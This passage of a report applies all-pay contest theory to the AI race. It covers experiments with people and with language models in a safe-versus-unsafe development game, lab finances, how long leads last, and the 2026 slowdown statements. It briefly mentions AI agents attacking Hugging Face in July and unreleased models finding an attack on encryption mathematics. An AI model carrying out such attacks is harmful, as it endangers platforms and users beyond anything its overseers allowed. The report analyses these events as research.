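Adding a single parameter, a bonus of 7.5, brings the model's predictions reasonably close to the data in four of the five treatments. The common-value treatment with inaccurate signals still does not fit, which suggests that the failure there is separate from overspending. However, the bonus was chosen to fit the data, and it fits averages better than individual choices. With the bonus, the model predicts that participants with a private value of 30 will spend more than 30 about a quarter of the time at p = 0.9.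 In the last 20 periods of the 2015 sample, none did, though 14 per cent of their efforts were exactly 30.

With private values, the theory predicts how correlation changes effort better than it predicts how much people spend, so people who are predicted to earn small rents can easily make losses instead.

### People in an idealised AI race

Two experiments from 2026 use a game about AI development and are relevant to the trade-off between speed and safety and to how competitors respond to each other's moves. Neither varies the correlation of beliefs, and the players have no private information. Both players know the prize and the rules, and they see each other's progress and accumulated risk after every round.

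In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 340 people recruited online completed a game in which they were paired as rival companies. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid slightly more. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth onwards had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

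Only players who won or tied risked a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the treatment's maximum probability (10, 60 or 90 per cent).

As in an all-pay contest, even the smallest lead is enough to win, so players are strongly tempted to choose Unsafe even when the maximum risk is 90 per cent. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player's expected earnings rise to about 99 points. If both always choose Unsafe, their expected earnings are only 7 points each.

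From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was 60 or 90 per cent. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to compare the two higher levels and found no difference between them. They added the 10 per cent treatment after seeing the first results. Participants' attitudes to risk, measured with a choice of gambles before the race, did not predict their choices.

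The finding in the paper's title came from an exploratory analysis and is weaker than the title suggests. After rounds in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead cut their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, so players who were behind took more risks. That estimate is barely significant (p = 0.048) and is no longer significant if the analysis leaves out the player's first choice. After a player's own Unsafe choice, the estimated effect is slightly reversed, with leaders more likely to choose Unsafe again.

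The evidence for imitation is stronger. In the main regressions without interactions, an opponent's Unsafe choice more than doubled the odds that a player would choose Unsafe in the next round. But in another regression, which allows for lasting differences between pairs, the effects of the opponent's choice and the player's position both narrowly miss significance at the 5 per cent level. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that these are associations, because every choice depends on the whole history of the race.

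### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on the same two-player game. The human study's two authors also worked on this paper. Each model played against copies of itself, and the paper compared 60 sequences of choices per model with 340 from people.

| Player | Unsafe choices, first five rounds |
|---|---|
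| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

Groups with similar averages can behave very differently. Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences of choices and positions and found eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, while every sequence from Claude Opus 5 fell into just two. That model almost always chose Unsafe when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and almost never when it was 90 per cent, whereas people's choices hardly changed with the risk. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, but over half of its sequences fitted none of the common patterns.

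The opponent's previous choice best predicted the next choice made by people and by Claude Sonnet 5, while the gap in progress best predicted GPT-5-nano's.

In small trials with three, four and five players, the number of rivals had no consistent effect on how often models chose Unsafe. GPT-5-nano did so 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 per cent. Adding players also changed the payoffs and the length of the prompt, so these trials cannot isolate the effect of more competition. Instructions had a much larger effect. Telling a model to act as a highly risk-seeking executive instead of a very cautious one raised its rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points.

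Pham and colleagues also tested whether Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven, could follow the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 per cent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 per cent. A model can therefore make plausible choices in such a race without having worked out their expected payoffs.

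## Whether AI developers fit the assumptions

Unlike participants in an experiment, who lose all the money they spend, AI developers get some of theirs back. Developers also aren't told how closely their beliefs match those of their rivals, whereas the experimenter tells participants how likely their values are to match.

### What a developer behind the leader gets back

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at more than $210 billion for the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. The four firms plan to spend $720–740 billion over the full year.

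OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing power from firms like these and commit to it years in advance. By 10 November 2026, Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Of that, $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027, slightly more than the company would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. OpenAI has committed to about $750 billion by the end of the decade, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026).

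These commitments are only partly sunk. AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026), an investor newsletter, counts about $213.8 billion of Anthropic's total, nearly a quarter, as cancellable or conditional. A developer may also be able to rent out spare computing power. In the third quarter, Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term capacity, which cost significantly more than its multi-year contracts, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). Anyone with spare capacity could probably have found a customer then. But if the technology disappointed everybody, all developers would have spare capacity at the same time, so they would recover least when a shared forecast had been too high.

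Developers that are behind also have customers. The table's figures for Anthropic are from its prospectus, as reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) and CNA's *Anthropic's quarterly loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. OpenAI's revenue figure is from The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), and its loss figure is from PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

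| | Anthropic, 2025 | Anthropic, Q3 2026 | OpenAI, Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.6bn | $17.0bn | $10bn |
| Operating loss | $8.1bn | $0.6bn | $10.9bn |
| Operating costs covered by revenue | 36% | 97% | 48% |
| Status of the figures | Annual accounts, which US rules require a company to have audited | Unaudited | Unaudited, from unnamed sources |

OpenAI took in about three-fifths as much revenue as the market leader, whereas the loser of an all-pay contest receives nothing. The comparison is rough because the companies count revenue differently. The totals also combine the cost of training new models with the cost of serving customers, so they don't show how much of the cost of racing the companies recover.

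Annualised revenue is a weaker measure than either set of accounts. OpenAI's figure was $50 billion at the end of November, but it includes recent usage projected over a full year. The company's actual third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $40 billion a year.

Some developers also own part of a rival. Observer lists Google and Microsoft among the partners in a $26 billion private placement of Anthropic shares. Google's models compete with Anthropic's, but Google would share in the profit if Anthropic won the race.

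The largest prize may still lie ahead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as a plan to automate AI research and a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. A developer that believes this may regard today's revenue as a consolation prize and still behave as if the race had only one winner.

### How long a lead lasts

The Epoch Capabilities Index, produced by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, and that the median leader has held it for about seven weeks.

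Those figures are for individual models, and a new leader often comes from the same developer as the old one. In Epoch AI's table of scores, four OpenAI models in a row held the top place between December 2025 and June 2026. OpenAI's six-month lead therefore appears as several shorter ones.

It can also be unclear who leads. ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had overtaken GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 points to 160. In another edition of Epoch AI's table, GPT-5.5 Pro leads by 161.3 to 161.0. The confidence intervals, 158–170 and 158–169, overlap almost completely. The all-pay contest assumes that even the smallest lead wins everything, but here even specialists can't tell which model is ahead.

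Customers do react to better models, though. OpenAI's sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September 2026, then stayed flat for two months. The people quoted by Hindustan Times blamed the flat sales largely on the poor reception of GPT-6.2. This looks like a series of contests for temporary prizes. Each contest may be fairly decisive, but a developer that loses one can still compete in the next.

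### What this does to the all-pay result

The known-value contest from the first section can be adapted to each of these departures. Suppose two developers both value the lead at 30, so total effort averages 30 and rents are zero. The totals below were calculated for this report. The two spillover rows use the method from *Asymmetric all-pay auctions with spillovers* (Betto and Thomas, 2024).

| Change to the contest | Average total spending | Total rents |
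|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 0 |
| Each developer recovers half of what it spends | 60 (30 after recovery) | 0 |
| Coming second is worth 20 | 10 | 40 |
| Coming second is worth 20, and a third developer enters | 50 | 0 |
| Each unit of the loser's spending adds 0.5 to the winner's prize | 35.7 | 0 |
| Each unit of the winner's spending gives the loser 0.5 | 25.6 | 12.8 |

If developers recover half their outlay, each unit of spending costs them half a unit, so they spend twice as much and lose the same amount as before. Headline capital spending can therefore be far higher than effort as defined here.

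A second prize reduces racing only if every developer is sure to win a prize. If the prizes are 30 and 20, two developers are each sure of at least 20, so they compete only for the extra 10. With three developers, one will get nothing, and in the symmetric equilibrium their competition uses up the full value of both prizes. The current runner-up's revenue is therefore a reason to expect restraint only if no other serious contender is trying to take its place.

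The effect of a spillover on effort also depends on who benefits. If the winner can build on the loser's discoveries, beating a rival that has spent x is worth 30 + 0.5x. As before, the gain from one more unit of effort must equal its cost, so the rival's effort has density 1/(30 + 0.5x) at x, which makes high effort more likely. If instead the loser can copy the winner, losing to a rival that has spent x brings in 0.5x, so winning is worth only 30 − 0.5x more than losing, and both developers exert less effort. A discovery that helps a rival equally whether it wins or loses doesn't change either developer's effort.

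AI developers seem to experience spillovers of both kinds. In distillation, a developer trains its own system on the outputs of a rival's model. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) points out that distillation also brings Anthropic revenue, because its imitators pay for the outputs they copy.

Betto and Thomas prove that a two-player contest with spillovers has exactly one equilibrium and that the player with higher costs can be the one that earns a rent. In their example, a player's prize loses much of its value once the rival's effort passes 0.5. The first player's cost is the square of its effort, and the second player's cost is the effort itself, which is higher over the whole relevant range. But above 0.5, each extra unit of effort costs the second player less, so it chooses high efforts more often. These efforts reduce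 the value of the first player's prize enough to discourage that player from competing. If the reduction is large enough, the second player earns a rent and the first earns nothing. A subsidy for a lagging developer could therefore leave it worse off.

Betto and Thomas also model a "war of investment", in which the winner keeps some of its capital and benefits more if the loser invested less. In their worked example, the expected length of the conflict halves if the stronger firm's strength doubles and the weaker firm's stays the same.

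Both players in these models know everything about each other, so the results don't cover correlated private beliefs. But the effect of correlation persists under simple versions of the first two changes. If the loser in the example with values of 15 and 30 receives half of what winning would have been worth to it, every effort halves, and racing intensity still peaks when values match two-thirds of the time, at 12.5 instead of 25. If both developers recover the same share of their outlay, effort net of the recovered amount doesn't change.

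### Limits on spending

Even the largest firms are nearing the limit of what they can fund from their own income. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta had a combined free cash flow of minus $45.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, down from $36.4 billion a year earlier, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which summarizes Financial Times reporting. They can borrow more, and have done so. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that five large technology firms issued $218 billion in bonds in nine months. Lenders therefore help determine how much these firms can spend, and they read much the same forecasts as the developers.

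Einy and colleagues show that some caps on spending raise expected total effort. Suppose two developers value winning at 30 and 15, and both know these values. Without a cap, the weaker developer gives up half the time and total effort averages 11.25. If neither can spend more than 7, the stronger developer can no longer outbid the weaker one, so both spend 7, each wins half the time, and total effort is 14. A cap below about 5.6 would reduce total effort. A shortage of chips or credit that holds back the leader might therefore keep a laggard in the race.

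### What developers learn from the same places

AI developers train their models on much of the same public text and read the same papers. If an approach fails at one laboratory, it has probably failed at another that tried it, even if neither publishes the result. Their private signals are correlated because both results depend on the same fact about the technology.

There is little direct evidence of how strongly AI developers' private beliefs are correlated. The closest measure is how quickly others catch up with the leader. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. A developer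 that finds something new can therefore expect rivals to match its performance within months. But a rival might catch up by making the same discovery, by reading about it or by distilling the leader's model, and only the first suggests that the two had similar private evidence beforehand.

Researchers who change employers bring knowledge of methods, which makes the two laboratories' capabilities more alike, and knowledge of their former employer's plans, which is a private signal about a rival. In Chen's model, such a signal reduces effort. These moves happen at the highest level. Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, and John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, worked at Anthropic before he became chief scientist of Thinking Machines. These moves don't show how much either man's beliefs about the race changed his new colleagues' budgets.

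Benchmarks and forecasts are easier to assess because their results are public. Some that look separate have common origins. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes MirrorCode, a test that Epoch AI developed with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In the test, a model rebuilds real programs from scratch. A developer that checked MirrorCode against other work by METR or Epoch AI would not get a fully independent opinion. Epoch AI's index also draws on seven of the benchmarks that it had recently begun to track.

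Epoch AI's confidence intervals indicate what a developer can learn from the index. GPT-5, released in August 2025, has an interval of 147–156, entirely below the 158–170 of GPT-5.5 Pro, released eight months later. The index is therefore good evidence that the whole field is advancing, but it provides almost none on whether GPT-5.5 Pro or Claude Fable 5 is better. Developers that follow it will agree on the common part of their prospects and still have to rely on private evidence about the gap between them.

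This kind of agreement differs from correlation between private signals. Everyone knows that everyone else can read the index, so the index works like the public announcements discussed earlier, which can weaken correlation.

### What they keep to themselves

A developer knows most about the models it has not yet released, and no public index covers those. In November 2026, Axios reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believed their companies' most powerful internal models could no longer be safely released, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. *AI leaders beg* (2026), Ya Libnan's reprint of a later Axios article, repeats this account and adds that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards. Rivals presumably learned of this only when Anthropic announced it.

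Finances were also private. Some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from roughly $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion after the company disclosed financial details at an investor event, according to CNA. If those details caused the change, outsiders had misjudged the value of its position by a quarter or more. Rival developers may have guessed better than the investors, but they probably had not seen the accounts either.

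Private evidence may not be independent. The employees in the Axios report were worried about different models that only their own colleagues could see, yet they reached similar conclusions. One would expect this if both laboratories' private signals about danger reflected the same underlying facts, but also if the employees had followed the same public debate for months or if reporters had mostly heard from worried people.

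### Why budgets that move together prove little

Between January and July 2026, all four firms in Fitzgerald's figures raised their spending plans for the year. Amazon raised its plan from $200 billion to $220 billion, Google from $175–185 billion to $195–205 billion, and Meta from $115–135 billion to $130–145 billion. Microsoft announced $175 billion, compared with an earlier estimate of at least $140 billion.

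Correlated private signals would explain this, but so would growing demand across firms. Miller (2026), in *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars*, links the spending to strong growth in both companies' cloud businesses, and a firm with more customers needs more machines whatever it believes about the race. Managers may also copy a rival they think is better informed, or spend more because they expect the rival to. Higher chip prices would also raise every firm's budget without adding computing power.

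In the theory, spending is also weak evidence of correlation, even if demand, prices and imitation play no part. The table uses the equilibrium of the example with private values of 15 and 30. Its last column shows how closely the two developers' efforts would move together over many races.

| Chance s that values match | Correlation between values | Correlation between efforts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
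| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 0.67 (2/3) | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.23 |

Once developers' values match more than two-thirds of the time, a stronger correlation between values no longer makes efforts more correlated. High-value developers become more likely to face each other, but they also choose low efforts more often, and the two effects nearly cancel. An observer who measured a correlation of about 0.24 between efforts could not tell whether values were private and moderately correlated or whether each developer knew its rival's value, as in the bottom row. Four firms that revise their budgets a few times a year also provide far less data than this calculation assumes, too little to estimate any correlation precisely.

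### Private information or plain disagreement

Two developers may hold different beliefs because they have seen different evidence or because they interpret the same evidence differently. Contest theory usually assumes that they have seen different evidence. The developers start from the same odds, known as a common prior, and differ only in their private signals. If one learned the other's estimate, it would treat it as evidence and revise its own. The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that people with a common prior cannot keep holding different estimates once those estimates are common knowledge between them. Developers that still disagree after years of open argument must therefore have started from different priors or be misreporting what they believe.

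Suppose one developer thinks the lead is worth 30, the other thinks it is worth 15, and they truthfully share these estimates. If the estimates came from equally good private signals about a common prize, both developers would revise them to 22.5, and total effort would average 22.5. If the developers simply disagree, neither changes its mind, and they compete like developers with known values of 30 and 15. Total effort then averages 11.25, half as much as in the first case.

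To predict how correlated beliefs affect AI developers, one also has to know whether the developers would learn from each other's beliefs. If they would not, the beliefs work like private values, and correlation can raise racing intensity considerably. Otherwise, the beliefs work like signals about a common value, where correlation made little difference.

Public statements are poor evidence on this question because they reflect interests as well as beliefs. Jensen Huang, who rejects the idea that the industry needs to slow down, heads Nvidia, which sells chips to the industry. Laboratories that warn of danger may hope for rules that their smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

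Better data would come from inside the companies. Dated internal forecasts would show whether a rival's good results changed a developer's view of the technology or only its view of the rival. Anthropic's prospectus offers a natural test, because it gave competitors detailed information about the company's revenue and costs at a known time. Budgets that separated training from serving customers would help isolate demand, since having more customers mainly increases spending on serving them.

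Researchers could also measure how strongly developers react to each other by studying events that change one developer's spending without changing anyone's beliefs. Microsoft cut its 2026 plan from $175 billion to $170 billion in October because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. The delay gave rivals no information about the value of the prize, so correlated signals could not have explained any cuts they made in response. Amazon and Google left their plans unchanged, and Meta raised the lower end of its range. One small delay is too little evidence to draw a conclusion, particularly because the firms share some suppliers, but a few dozen such events could be enough.

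### The pacing statements of 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI development. It described the pressure on each company not to slow down alone. Schulman wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms".

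On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Fudenberg and Koh, who developed their model in response to the essay, list Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk among the supporters.

By then the employees' letter was public, and everyone knew that in July AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Each developer also had its own test results, training plans and internal models, most of which the others could not see. A laboratory cannot gather new evidence about danger in nine hours, so the other leaders must either have been ready to endorse a slower pace before they read the essay or have decided quickly that silence would look bad.

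OpenAI and Anthropic could have proposed a slowdown because of correlated private signals, but they also had other reasons. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* describes several. Reed Albergotti of Semafor argues that slower development suits the laboratories because each new model costs so much more than the last. Rivals that agreed privately to slow down might also break competition law, and OpenAI has asked lawmakers whether a joint slowdown would be legal. A public call for government action carries less of that risk.

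Endorsements can also be insincere. In the earlier example of alarmed and reassured developers, an alarmed developer that couldn't see its rival's progress held back only if it was confident enough that its rival was alarmed too. An honest statement of alarm would provide that confidence, but a reassured developer also gains when its rival slows down, so it has an incentive to make the same statement and keep racing. The four endorsements are therefore weaker evidence of what the developers believe than they seem. The employees' letter may be more informative, since a researcher has less to gain than a chief executive from misleading a rival laboratory, but its signatories asked only for the means to slow down later.

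Actions that set a developer back are harder to fake than statements. The prospectus Anthropic filed in October committed it to accept outside evaluators but, on Mowshowitz's reading, not to slow down alone. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that on 30 November Amodei announced that the company had postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks and was moving more than a hundred employees to safety and related work. A developer reassured about the risks would have been less willing to accept this delay, because six weeks is almost as long as the median model stays at the top of Epoch AI's index. But smaller research projects continued, and rivals had no obvious way to check how much work had stopped.

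Spending plans barely changed between July, when the four large firms expected to spend $720–745 billion, and October, when they expected to spend $720–740 billion. This is weak evidence against a slowdown, because much of the money pays for serving customers and the firms had signed many of the contracts long before. Neither the budgets nor the endorsements can establish whether the developers' private signals about danger were correlated before September. The risk assessments that each laboratory wrote for its own use in the first half of 2026 might show this. If the assessments became more alarming in the same months, before any public news that could explain the change, the laboratories had probably found the same warning signs separately.
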